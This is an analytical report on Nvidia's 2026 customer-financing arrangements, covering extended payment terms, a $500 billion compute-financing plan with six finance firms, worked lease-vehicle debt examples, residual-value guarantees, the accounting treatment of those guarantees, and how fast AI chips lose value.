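### Giving buyers longer to pay

Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it now allows between 90 days and a year for some large data-centre projects. This is a form of short-term credit. A company that would otherwise have borrowed at 5% saves about $50 million in interest if it gets an extra year to pay for $1 billion of equipment.

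As a result, Nvidia's receivables, the money customers owe for goods they have already received, rose from $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion between April and July 2026. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reported that the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60.

Higher sales explain part of the increase. If customers had taken 45 days to pay, they would have owed Nvidia about $48 billion on the July quarter's revenue of $96.2 billion. The other $15 billion or so is extra credit from slower collection. This extra credit helps explain why Nvidia's cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion in one quarter, although larger stocks of parts and higher tax payments also contributed.

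If a customer fails before paying, Nvidia bears the loss, because it has already delivered the goods. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers for other companies, so these five may not be the companies that will use the equipment.

Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, presented the longer payment terms as a way to fund buyers other than the largest cloud companies. Nvidia says it gives these terms only to investment-grade customers, which would exclude most AI clouds. If so, the credit has little to do with Nvidia's stated reason for supporting customers, since these buyers can already borrow cheaply. They may have had the bargaining power to ask for longer terms. Some of the largest cloud companies were spending more on equipment than their businesses brought in, and would have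 welcomed a delay in paying.

### Why one total misleads

On Nvidia's August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said the figures in the CFO commentary added up to about $500 billion, and asked whether that was the total of Nvidia's investments in its ecosystem. Tunguz arrived at $581 billion by including shares that Nvidia already owned.

About half of either total, $279 billion, is money Nvidia has committed to its own suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. Kress pointed this out in her reply to Arya. Nvidia needs both to build products it expects to sell, so this spending is a business cost rather than support for customers. Another $62 billion is for cloud services, data centres and equipment that Nvidia intends to use itself. Both totals also include the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed after the quarter ended.

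The support for customers in place at the end of July was smaller, and its parts measure different things:

| Support | Amount | What the figure measures | How Nvidia could lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | $99 billion | Current value, including some suppliers | The shares fall below the price it paid |
| Shares promised | $25 billion | Promise to invest, with conditions | It invests and the shares then fall |
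| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Promise to pay, which shrinks as others buy | The capacity goes unsold |
| Leases to hand over | $20 billion | Promise to pay rent | No replacement tenant will pay as much |
| Lease guarantees | $3.5 billion | Maximum exposure before escrow | An AI cloud stops paying its rent |
| Unpaid bills | $63.1 billion | Sales that Nvidia has not yet collected | A buyer cannot pay |

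Nvidia has already paid for the shares, though it paid less than $99 billion for them. It has promised $81 billion to invest, rent capacity and lease buildings, but expects other companies to take on much of the rented capacity and the leases. It would lose the full $3.5 billion on its guarantees only if every tenant defaulted before paying any rent and the escrow money proved worthless. Adding that $3.5 billion to money already spent counts an unlikely loss as if it had happened.

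If nobody else bought the capacity or took over the leases, Nvidia would have to pay about $18 billion of the $81 billion by the end of January 2027 and $9 billion in the year after that. The company had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities at the end of July, and its operations had brought in $74.4 billion in six months. It could comfortably make these payments as long as chip sales stayed anywhere near their current level.

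However, a single event could trigger losses on most of these promises, so Nvidia's position was riskier than it can seem when each is considered separately. If demand for compute fell sharply, AI clouds would have unsold capacity, some would struggle to pay their rent, and shares in AI companies would probably drop. With CoreWeave alone, Nvidia stood to lose sales and the value of its CoreWeave shares while paying for the capacity that CoreWeave could no longer sell. Nvidia would have to cover such losses largely with cash from selling chips, in a market that already had too many.

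## What Nvidia and the six firms agreed in August 2026

By July 2026 Nvidia had spent or promised tens of billions of dollars of its own to help customers buy its chips. Under the plan it announced on 10 August, outside investors would put up $500 billion or more, and six finance firms would decide which customers received the money. The parties signed only preliminary documents, and Nvidia published few of the terms.

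### Six memorandums

The memorandums appear to cover six separate arrangements. "We're announcing six partnerships today," Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC (2026) in a joint interview with executives of all the firms. Apollo's lawyers, Paul, Weiss, described its platform as "one of six such partnerships". KKR and BlackRock also had their own lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (*Kirkland Advises KKR in Strategic Financing Partnership with NVIDIA*, 2026) and Latham & Watkins (*Latham Represents BlackRock in Connection With NVIDIA's Partnership With Capital Providers*, 2026). Separate agreements could differ in size, the customers they serve and what Nvidia promises, and would leave the firms free to compete for the same customer. Roytburg reported two days after the announcement that the extent of each deal was still unknown.

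Nvidia said in the press release that the partnerships were "subject to execution of the final agreements". In their legal notices at the end of the release, BlackRock and Blackstone each called theirs a "potential strategic partnership". Nvidia repeated the condition when it announced its results on 26 August, and warned in its quarterly report that the memorandums and other preliminary arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements". Public companies routinely add such warnings, so this one doesn't mean Nvidia doubted the plan. But its letter of intent with OpenAI, for an investment of up to $100 billion, had ended in a $30 billion share purchase.

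Nvidia's executives spoke more firmly. On the 26 August earnings call, Kress, then chief financial officer, described "financing platforms that will raise over $500 billion of third-party capital".

None of the six firms gave its own figure in the press release. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, wrote that Blackstone already invests heavily in companies around Nvidia and that the announcement underlined its confidence in them. He did not mention raising money.

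### What the $500 billion covers

In a post explaining the plan, Nvidia described the figure as the total that all the platforms might raise over time. It said the money was not a single fund, a commitment to one customer or Nvidia revenue.

The $500 billion total is hard to judge because it has no deadline. Over five years, it would be $100 billion a year, about a seventh of the $700 billion that Gray told CNBC America lends each year for cars. Over ten years, it would be $50 billion a year. Nvidia set no yearly targets and no split between the firms, so outsiders can't tell whether a platform is behind schedule.

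Much of the money would become Nvidia's revenue, but only when the platforms spent it. On the August call, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at about $60 billion, and Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from it at about $40 billion. If the platforms paid for complete sites at those prices, about $330 billion of the $500 billion would go to Nvidia, roughly three and a half times its revenue in the quarter to July. If they bought only computing equipment, Nvidia would receive more.

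It is unclear which of these Nvidia means. It calls the arrangements compute financing platforms but says their purpose is to build AI infrastructure, and Brookfield and KKR also invest in power and data centres. Huang told CNBC that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion. At that price, $500 billion would pay for eight to ten gigawatts of complete sites. It would pay for about 12.5 gigawatts if spent only on Nvidia's equipment.

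Descriptions of the intended customers also varied. In the press release, Nvidia listed AI labs, other businesses and AI clouds. When CNBC's Becky Quick asked who would get the money, Huang answered "AI labs" and then added AI startups. Kress presented the platforms as support for the leading labs. If the platforms do mainly serve those labs, a handful of companies could owe most of the rent.

### How a deal would work

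Roytburg described the basic structure, which resembles the Valor fund's deals for xAI. A finance firm's special-purpose vehicle raises money from investors, buys Nvidia's equipment and leases it to a customer. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its running costs and then its lenders, and its owners keep the rest. If the customer stops paying, the vehicle tries to lease the equipment to somebody else.

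Nvidia and the firms have confirmed only parts of the plan. Brush and colleagues reported that other details came from an unnamed person who described the private plans to Bloomberg.

| Step | What Nvidia or the firms have said publicly | What Bloomberg reported from its unnamed source |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Outside investors provide it, through private and public financing | Private offerings and bonds from special-purpose vehicles, up to tens of billions of dollars at a time |
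| Choosing customers | Each finance firm assesses every deal independently | No further detail |
| Supplying compute | Customers get access to Nvidia's systems | The vehicles lease the compute to customers |
| Securing the debt | Executives compared it with home, car and aircraft loans | The compute is the collateral |
| Replacing a failed customer | Another company could take over the equipment | The financing could move to a different user |
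| First deals | Executives said they had plenty in preparation | Within months |

The evidence for the lease, which is central to the design, therefore comes mainly from the unnamed source. The source's account is plausible because Apollo and Blackstone had recently financed Anthropic's equipment in almost the same way. Nvidia did not say how much equity a vehicle would need. Executives indicated that the plan would focus on debt, but lenders usually want equity investors to take the first losses. In the Valor deals, equity covered about 35% of the equipment's cost.

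Nvidia stressed that the firms would "independently underwrite" the deals. Underwriting a loan means judging its risks and deciding whether to make it, and on what terms. According to Nvidia, the firms will look at the customer, demand, how fully the equipment will be used, the cash it will bring in and its residual value. A firm could therefore turn down a company that Nvidia wants to supply. Nvidia would still have a say, because it decides who gets scarce chips. When Quick suggested that borrowers would have "Nvidia's stamp of approval", Huang did not object.

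He said instead that Nvidia would specify the systems' design so that another company could take over the equipment and run it if anything went wrong. "There will always be a customer for that computing platform," he said. That may be true, but lenders also need to know what the new customer will pay, because a price low enough to attract one may not cover the debt payments.

Replacing a failed customer is also difficult in practice because the racks sit in a building with its own power and cooling, which that customer may be leasing. A new user would have to take over the site or wait for the equipment to be moved, and the vehicle would earn nothing in the meantime. The law firm BCLP's *Keep the infra in AI infra* argued that the real question for lenders is whether compute can bring in durable, transferable income as the technology changes. Nvidia may cover part of a fall in the equipment's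 value in some deals, but it promised nothing as broad as Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's lenders.

Gray expected private lenders to provide the first debt. He told CNBC that a new project has no income for its first few years and that public investors prefer investments that already produce income. Once rent is coming in, the vehicle could sell bonds to the public and use the proceeds to repay its private lenders.

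Axios expected much of the money to come through securitisation, in which a finance firm turns a stream of payments into bonds and sells them to many investors. Waldemar Szlezak, who runs digital infrastructure at KKR, told CNBC that the firms could divide the risk so that investors could choose how much to take. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, recommended the plan by comparing it to the mortgage-backed securities market he entered in the 1970s. Axios thought the comparison might give some readers "a pang of PTSD", presumably because losses on mortgage bonds helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

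### A $10 billion example

Nvidia and the firms have published no terms, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of compute with $2 billion of equity and $8 billion of debt at 7% a year. It repays all the debt over five years in equal yearly payments, so its lenders do not need the equipment to be worth anything after that.

For a debt D, an interest rate r and n yearly payments, each payment is D × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). Here the yearly payment, which lenders call the debt service, is about $1.95 billion.

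| Year | Interest | Debt repaid | Debt left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.56 billion | $1.39 billion | $6.61 billion |
| 2 | $0.46 billion | $1.49 billion | $5.12 billion |
| 3 | $0.36 billion | $1.59 billion | $3.53 billion |
| 4 | $0.25 billion | $1.70 billion | $1.82 billion |
| 5 | $0.13 billion | $1.82 billion | $0 |

Lenders want the vehicle to earn more than it owes them each year. They measure this with a cover ratio, which is the rent left after operating costs, divided by debt payments. To give a lender 1.3 times cover, the vehicle would need about $2.54 billion a year after operating costs. That is about 25 cents for each dollar of equipment, close to the 24 cents that owners need to recover in Epoch AI's cost model.

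After paying its lenders, the vehicle would have about $585 million a year for its owners. Over five years, they would earn about 14% a year before tax on their $2 billion, even if the equipment was worthless at the end. Any remaining value would be extra profit.

If the customer failed straight away and the only replacement paid 30% less rent, the vehicle's income would fall to $1.78 billion, assuming the tenant covers all the operating costs, as in the second Valor deal. The cover ratio would drop to 0.91, leaving the vehicle about $175 million a year short and its owners with nothing. A cash reserve of three months' debt service, similar to the one in CoreWeave's March loan, would cover the shortfall for a little over two and a half years.

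The same fall in rent causes a larger shortfall if the vehicle pays its own operating costs, because those costs do not fall with the rent. With costs of $300 million a year, cover would drop to 0.86 and the shortfall would grow to about $265 million. At 1.3 times cover, rent can fall 23% before lenders are no longer paid in full if the tenant pays the costs, and about 21% if the vehicle pays them.

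A shortfall would not always mean a loss for the lenders. For example, the customer might fail after two years, and the equipment might stand empty for six months before a new tenant takes it at the lower rent. The vehicle could still repay the debt about a year late if the lenders agreed to wait, the tenant paid the operating costs, and the equipment kept earning that rent through its sixth year.

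Dividing the debt would change who bears the risk. If $6 billion of it were senior, with first claim on the money, and $2 billion were junior, both at 7% for simplicity, the senior lenders would be due $1.46 billion a year and the junior lenders $490 million. After the 30% fall, the vehicle's $1.78 billion would still cover the senior payments 1.2 times, but the junior lenders would receive only about $310 million. An insurer that needs safe debt could buy the senior part and leave the junior to investors who want a higher return.

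Nvidia promised its customers "attractive rates", but the length of the loan affects the yearly cost more than the interest rate does. Cutting the rate from 9% to 7% would reduce the debt service in this example by about $105 million a year. Extending the loan from five years to seven, still at 7%, would reduce it by about $465 million a year, but the lenders would be relying on rent from older chips.

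### What each firm brings

Apollo has the most experience with deals like this. Its funds led the lending for xAI's chips and, with Blackstone, for Anthropic's equipment. When Quick asked how the Anthropic deal differed from Nvidia's plan, Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, called the new plan "another example". Apollo can also draw on Athene's retirement savings. Zelter told CNBC that global demand for long-term retirement products would be key to raising the money.

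Blackstone lent to CoreWeave when few others would, and Gray used that history to argue for the plan. He said that CoreWeave's borrowing costs had fallen dramatically since those early private loans, and that he expected the same for Anthropic and OpenAI once they went public. However, CoreWeave's cheapest loan relied on Meta's credit.

BlackRock has the widest reach among savers and pension funds. Fink told CNBC that it would raise money from pension funds across the world, in both private and public deals. BlackRock already has a relationship with Nvidia through the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a coalition that BlackRock, Microsoft, the Emirati investment vehicle MGX and others formed in 2024 to finance data centres, and that Nvidia committed to support. Fink wrote in the press release that the new plan deepened that relationship. He did not explain how the plan and the coalition would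 work together, but the coalition could pay for a building and a compute platform could pay for the chips inside it.

Brookfield has recently moved from power plants and data centres into compute. Its chief executive, Bruce Flatt, gave CNBC the most concrete example of a deal. He said that in the week before the announcement, Brookfield had agreed to put $9 billion, and Nvidia $1 billion, into a project in South Korea whose compute the internet company Naver would use. Flatt wanted to repeat that arrangement across the world. The arrangement does not quite match what Huang said in the same interview, that all the money would come from third parties, because Nvidia was supplying a tenth of the total. Taken literally, Huang's description would exclude any such contribution by Nvidia from the $500 billion.

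Nvidia also has money in KKR's part of the plan. KKR launched Helix Digital Infrastructure in June 2026, with more than $10 billion of committed capital, to provide data centres, power and connections for AI. KKR named Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the power company Vistra as fellow founding investors. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, leads Helix. According to Fierce Network's *PE firm KKR launches Helix to coordinate AI infrastructure projects*, Vistra is the preferred power supplier, Nvidia helps Helix deploy its data-centre designs, and other institutions can invest later. If Helix borrowed four dollars for each dollar of committed capital, as the vehicle does in the example above, its $10 billion would pay for $50 billion of infrastructure, which at Huang's prices is about one gigawatt at most.

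Goldman Sachs would mainly sell the debt. It hopes to be lead bookrunner on the public deals, which means it would collect investors' orders and help set the price. A lead bookrunner often also underwrites a bond sale, buying the bonds from the borrower and reselling them, so it bears the loss if investors want fewer than it expected. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, wrote that the bank hoped "to create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute".

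Goldman's asset-management arm would also earn returns on some of the debt. The bank could therefore earn fees for selling bonds to clients whose money it manages. Those clients would have good reason to check that investors with no ties to Goldman were paying the same price.

### How much of the money is new

Quick asked Fink whether this was new money or money that would have gone into AI anyway. Fink replied that BlackRock already had some of it and would be raising "quite a bit more". Brush and colleagues reported that executives also indicated many deals already in progress would qualify. Some of the $500 billion would therefore pay for equipment the firms were going to finance before Nvidia's announcement, but neither Nvidia nor the firms said how much.

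They also did not publish rules for what counts toward the $500 billion. The lending for Anthropic's equipment presumably would not count, since the chips are Google's. Brookfield's $9 billion for the Naver project might count, although the companies agreed to it a week before the announcement. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan on the day of the announcement, and it is unclear whether a similar loan would count in future if one of the six firms took part.

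The firms would probably have lent a lot to Nvidia's customers even without the memorandums. Roytburg cited a Goldman estimate that AI accounted for nearly a quarter of new investment-grade debt in America, and put AI investment for 2026 at close to $600 billion. If the platforms took five years to raise $500 billion, they would supply $100 billion a year, about a sixth of the 2026 investment figure.

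Gray and Zelter gave a reason to expect some additional money. Many investors limit how much they will lend to any one company, and some were reaching their limits on the largest cloud companies and AI labs. Gray argued that investors would lend more once they recognised the value of the compute, as a mortgage lender looks at the house as well as the buyer's income. Zelter added that a variety of partnerships would ease worries about depending on one company.

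The argument depends on the collateral, but lenders to CoreWeave in 2026 seem to have based their rates mainly on the customer's credit. If they treat the new platforms the same way, an investor that already holds as much OpenAI debt as it wants will not buy bonds from a vehicle that leases to OpenAI.

Solomon and Fink also pointed to the $9 trillion in American money market funds. That money would be new to AI, but savers keep it there because they can withdraw it at short notice, so they would want a higher return for tying it up in long-term debt. Gray said interest margins could widen if the borrowing became very large.

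The new money may not lead to many more chips at first. On the August call, Kress expected a supply shortage to limit Nvidia's sales at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied that sales would double that year, but Nvidia could supply enough for growth of only about 70%. Flatt likewise told CNBC that the difficulty was building fast enough, not finding finance. While the shortage lasts, the platforms would mostly affect which customers can afford the chips Nvidia can make.

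They would matter more to Nvidia's total sales once supply caught up with demand. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, told Bloomberg that the plan makes future demand more sensitive to credit conditions. A customer that relied on a platform to buy its chips would have to cut its orders if lenders lent less, even if its own business was still growing.

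## Nvidia's promise to cover part of the equipment's later value

Nobody knows what today's AI chips will sell for in five years, so they are awkward collateral for a long loan. Nvidia may take on part of that risk for some projects. In its post on the August plan, it wrote that it may provide "a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an ...". Residual-value support is a promise to pay investors some or all of the shortfall if equipment is worth less than an agreed sum on an agreed date. Meta made a similar promise about the buildings at its Hyperion campus.

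The statement does not yet commit Nvidia to anything. Nvidia will assess each project separately, and it added in its August filing that it would offer support "at our option". A lender therefore can't count on the money until Nvidia signs an agreement for the specific deal.

Nvidia is in some ways the natural company to make such a promise. Futurum, a technology research firm, argued in *Is the NVIDIA DSX Reference Design the Real Collateral* that lenders cannot predict how fast AI chips will lose value, because Nvidia controls when better ones come out. Futurum expected Nvidia's support to secure loans for borrowers whom lenders would otherwise narrowly turn down.

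### What the 25% leaves open

Nvidia has not defined an "opportunity". For a platform that buys $10 billion of equipment with $8 billion of debt, the most Nvidia could owe would vary widely with the definition:

| Possible meaning of "opportunity" | Total | 25% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The debt | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| The equipment | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The whole site, if equipment is two thirds of its cost | $15 billion | $3.75 billion |

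Nvidia might also mean that it would pay a quarter of any loss. If investors expected the equipment to be worth $2.5 billion and it sold for $1 billion, Nvidia would pay $375 million of the $1.5 billion shortfall, and investors would bear the rest.

Nvidia's risk depends on the date at which it guarantees the equipment's value, as well as the percentage it guarantees. Promising that equipment will be worth a quarter of its price after three years is much safer than promising the same after seven. Nvidia has not said what date it would use, or whether a customer's default could bring that date forward.

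Nvidia and the lenders would also need to agree on how to measure the equipment's value. A sale gives a real price, but selling thousands of racks at once could lower it. An appraisal avoids this problem, though Nvidia would want a high figure and the lenders a low one.

It is also unclear who would get Nvidia's money first. Paying senior lenders first would make fairly safe debt even safer. If Nvidia backed the junior debt, it would take on the risk that investors are least willing to hold. The owners might also want protection for their equity.

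Nvidia has not said what it would receive in return, beyond the sale of the equipment. It received warrants when it guaranteed AI clouds' leases, and when it guaranteed OpenAI's, it received a promise that the Ohio site would use almost only Nvidia systems. For this plan, it could charge the platforms a fee or ask for a share of the proceeds when equipment sells for more than the guaranteed value.

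### How Nvidia's payment would work

In a simple version of the support, the agreement would set a guaranteed value and a cap on what Nvidia pays. On the agreed date, Nvidia would pay the smaller of the cap and the shortfall of the market value below the guaranteed value. With G for the guaranteed value, V for the market value and C for the cap:

Payment = the smaller of C and (G − V), or zero if V is at least G.

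The table below assumes a guaranteed value of $4 billion and a cap of $2.5 billion.

| Market value | Shortfall | Nvidia pays | Loss left with investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $0 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Nvidia takes the first part of the loss here, and investors lose money only if the equipment sells for less than $1.5 billion. An agreement could instead make investors absorb the first $1.5 billion of the loss. Nvidia would then be much less likely to pay anything, even with the same $2.5 billion cap.

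### The $10 billion example with Nvidia's support

In the earlier example, a special-purpose vehicle borrowed $8 billion at 7% and repaid it all over five years. Nvidia has not disclosed its terms, but suppose it guarantees that the equipment will be worth $2.5 billion at the end of year five, with its payment capped at the same amount. Lenders could then let the vehicle leave $2.5 billion unpaid until that date, because they would expect to recover it from the sale of the equipment, from Nvidia, or from both.

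The vehicle repays the other $5.5 billion in equal yearly payments of about $1.34 billion and pays $175 million a year in interest on the $2.5 billion. This brings its debt service to about $1.52 billion a year instead of $1.95 billion. To cover its debt service 1.3 times, it needs about $1.97 billion a year in rent after operating costs, 22% less than the roughly $2.54 billion it would otherwise need.

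If the equipment then sells for $1 billion, the vehicle passes that to the lenders and Nvidia pays the remaining $1.5 billion. If it sells for $3 billion, Nvidia pays nothing and the owners keep the $500 million left after the debt.

The law firm BCLP, in its list of questions for lenders, asked whether repayment would really come from a project's cash flow, its leases, residual value or corporate support. In this example, rent repays $5.5 billion of the debt. Repaying the other $2.5 billion depends on the used equipment's value and Nvidia's credit.

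The lower rent has costs. Borrowing $2.5 billion for longer adds about $325 million of interest over the five years. The vehicle also owes more at every stage:

| End of year | Debt left without support | Debt left with support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.61 billion | $7.04 billion |
| 2 | $5.12 billion | $6.02 billion |
| 3 | $3.53 billion | $4.93 billion |
| 4 | $1.82 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $2.50 billion, due at once |

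If the customer failed after three years, lenders would be owed $1.4 billion more than in the original example, and Nvidia's promise would not take effect for another two years. A guarantee that applied only at the end of the loan could therefore leave lenders more exposed midway through it.

The owners would also take more risk. At the lower rent, they would receive about $455 million a year after debt service, down from $585 million. If the equipment sold for $2.5 billion or less, their return would be about 4.5% a year, compared with 14% before. To earn 14%, they would need to sell the equipment for about $3.3 billion, a third of its original price. Owners who doubted they could get that much would charge a higher rent than the lenders required, so the customer would get only part of the 22% saving.

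Nvidia could profit from the deal even if it paid the full $2.5 billion. Its gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July, so $10 billion of sales would leave about $7.5 billion after production costs, assuming Nvidia received the whole price. Paying the full $2.5 billion five years later would use up a third of that. But Nvidia gains this profit from the promise only if it leads to a sale that would not otherwise have happened. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell them to another buyer without making such a promise.

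### Why this is not a guarantee of the rent

In the example, Nvidia's support protects investors if the equipment is later worth little, but not if the customer stops paying rent. A guarantee of the rent would cover that risk.

| What happens | Residual-value support pays | A rent guarantee pays |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays all its rent; equipment sells for $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
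| Customer fails in year two; equipment sells for $3 billion in year five | Nothing | The missing rent |
| Customer fails in year two; equipment sells for $1 billion in year five | $1.5 billion | The missing rent |

If a replacement customer paid 30% less, the vehicle would receive $1.38 billion a year and owe $1.52 billion. Nvidia would not have to cover the lenders' shortfall of about $135 million a year. Lenders would therefore still need to examine the customer's finances closely, consistent with Nvidia's statement that its support should complement independent underwriting and not replace it. But they would have less reason to assess the equipment's value themselves for the guaranteed $2.5 billion, since Nvidia would cover losses from a wrong estimate.

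Although the Ohio contract is called a "Residual Value Guaranty", certain defaults by the tenant trigger payment, according to Nvidia's filing. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) presented the contract as backing the data centres' value and not OpenAI's rent. If similar defaults triggered payment for the compute platforms, lenders would have more protection than in the example, because they would not have to wait until year five.

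### Wrong-way risk

A guarantee is worth less if the guarantor is likely to be in financial trouble when the payment falls due. Lenders call this wrong-way risk. A small insurer that covers only houses in one valley has the same problem, since a flood would bring in all the claims at once and damage its own office.

Nvidia would have to pay when used chips were cheap. If an oversupply of compute had made them cheap, customers would also order fewer new chips, and some would buy used equipment instead. Nvidia's income would then fall while it was paying these claims, and its other support for customers could become expensive at the same time.

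The risk is smaller if older chips lose value because Nvidia has released a much better one, since it would then be selling large quantities of the new chip while owing money on the old equipment. Nvidia would have some reason to delay a new chip, or to keep improving the software for old ones, to protect the values it had guaranteed. Delay seems unlikely, because the profit from a successful new generation would be far larger than the payments, and a rival could release its own chip anyway.

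If the 25% applies to the money the platforms raise, Nvidia's support could total at most $125 billion, a figure Nvidia has not itself disclosed. It would reach that ceiling only if the platforms raised the full $500 billion and it gave every deal the maximum support, but it has spoken of support "in some cases". The ceiling would be higher if the 25% applied to whole sites that the platforms only partly financed.

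The $125 billion would fall due at different times. If the platforms raised $100 billion a year for five years, and Nvidia gave every deal full support for five years, $25 billion of guaranteed value would come due each year. If the equipment fetched 40% of its guaranteed value, as in the example, Nvidia would owe $15 billion a year.

At its current profits, Nvidia could easily afford that. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) put its net income at $64.9 billion for the third quarter, so $15 billion is about three weeks' profit. Earnings would have to fall by roughly 94% before $15 billion equaled a full year's profit. This promise alone is unlikely to threaten Nvidia, but it would be more of a strain in combination with the Ohio guarantee and the company's other commitments.

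Investors could also rely on Nvidia more than they realise. A pension fund might buy debt from all six firms' platforms to spread its risk, but still depend on Nvidia, which had guaranteed the last part of every loan.

### The effect on Nvidia's accounts

Fortune (2026) described the plan as keeping Nvidia's risk "limited and off the balance sheet". US accounting rules would keep most, but not all, of a residual-value promise off the balance sheet. The promise could also change how much revenue Nvidia reports, and when.

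Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's revenue standard, Topic 606, the accounting depends largely on whether the buyer gains control of the equipment. If Nvidia promised only to make up a shortfall in value, the platform could still use, lease or sell the equipment as it liked, so Nvidia could generally record the sale once control passed to the buyer. Nvidia would account for the promise separately under the board's standard on guarantees, Topic 460, by estimating the promise's value and recording it as a liability. It would also subtract that amount from the revenue from the sale, because part of the price was payment for the guarantee.

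Suppose the equipment in the example has a 70% chance of selling for at least $2.5 billion, a 20% chance of selling for $1 billion, and a 10% chance of being worthless. Nvidia's expected payment is 0.2 × $1.5 billion + 0.1 × $2.5 billion, or $550 million. Discounted over five years at 7%, that is about $390 million, though a real valuation would add something for risk. Nvidia would therefore report about $9.6 billion of revenue instead of $10 billion. If it never had to pay, it would eventually add the $390 million to its income. If a larger payment became probable and Nvidia could estimate it, Nvidia would have to record the extra loss then, perhaps years before paying.

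The rules are stricter about a promise to buy the equipment back. Suppose the platform could require Nvidia to buy it for $2.5 billion in year five, and everyone expected the market price to be well below that. The platform would have a strong reason to use the option, so Nvidia would generally have to treat the original sale as a lease. If it were an operating lease, an ordinary rental, Nvidia would report the $7.5 billion difference between the sale and buyback prices as revenue gradually, at $1.5 billion a year. Nvidia could therefore report first-year revenue of either $9.6 billion or $1.5 billion depending on which promise it made, even if the two might cost it similar amounts.

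Nvidia calls its support "residual-value based", which sounds more like covering a shortfall than buying equipment back, though that would depend on the contracts. Some guarantees fall under separate rules for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. Nvidia already treats its guarantees of AI clouds' leases as derivatives. It described their fair value as "not significant", although it could owe up to $3.5 billion on them.

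The balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to how much Nvidia could lose. The maximum exposure, which companies disclose in the notes to their accounts, is more useful. In its August filing, Nvidia reported a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion from its guarantees, all of it for data-centre leases and none for the six firms' platforms.

### Is the support lower than in other deals?

Nvidia says its support is "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements". It did not name those arrangements, but its support can be roughly compared with the backing other chip suppliers have given their customers.

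Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's equipment is the closest match. It covers $30 billion of $34.5 billion of debt, or 87%. In the $10 billion example, Nvidia's $2.5 billion would cover 31% of the debt. Broadcom must also step in if Anthropic defaults during the lease, while Nvidia in the example pays only at the end of the lease, and only if the equipment is worth too little. Nvidia's claim holds up well against this deal even if "opportunity" means the whole site, which would make the cap $3.75 billion, or 47% of the debt.

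In August 2025 TeraWulf, which owns data centres, announced that Google would back about $3.2 billion of lease payments from its tenant Fluidstack, an AI cloud company. The leases were worth about $6.7 billion over ten years, so Google covered a little under half. Google received warrants that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf. Its share was larger than Nvidia's 25%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Google backed rent rather than the value of equipment.

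AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in this kind of chip, took a different approach in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it deploys AMD's chips and meets other targets. The warrants may help OpenAI pay for equipment, but they give OpenAI's lenders no claim on AMD. AMD also reportedly backed a $300 million loan to the AI cloud Crusoe, but that loan is too small to be a useful guide to deals worth tens of billions.

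The comparison with Broadcom is the best support for Nvidia's claim, but it covers only one deal and depends on assumed terms. Nvidia's guarantee for Ohio, signed the same month, shows that the 25% limit does not apply to everything the company does for customers.

A smaller guarantee is good for Nvidia's shareholders but may not satisfy lenders. Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, found that some lenders wanted stronger guarantees than Nvidia had first outlined. Three banking sources outside the original group of firms said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal unless income from investment-grade customers covered the debt. Another source expected tens of billions of dollars of loans then in preparation to have strong guarantees and contracts. Nvidia replied that financing structures would "vary as this market develops".

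These sources were mostly anonymous, and bankers negotiating with Nvidia have an interest in saying it should promise more. But their doubts are consistent with CoreWeave's August loan, on which lenders charged a high margin because it relied partly on used chips. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Reuters that Wall Street was "much more conservative" than Nvidia about whether its most specialised chips could earn money for ten years. If lenders expect only five or six years, a guarantee of a quarter of the price may cover too little of the value they think they could lose.

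## How fast AI chips lose value

Nvidia and its lenders may disagree about how long chips last partly because they measure different things. A chip's physical life is how long it runs before it fails for good. Its accounting life is how many years its owner spreads its cost over when calculating profit. Lenders care more about the rent a chip brings in, and about its resale price if the rent stops. These measures can give very different results. An A100, the chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rents for over a dollar an hour, but a used one sells for less than a sixth of its launch price.

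### How long chips run

The few available records suggest that AI chips seldom fail permanently. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites replacement data from Delta, a supercomputer at an American research centre. Its operators ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and replaced six chips in total. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 rate is based on about two replacements in under five months.

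A much higher failure rate, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions rather than dead chips, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. Interruptions cost the owner some rent, but the lenders still have the chips as collateral.

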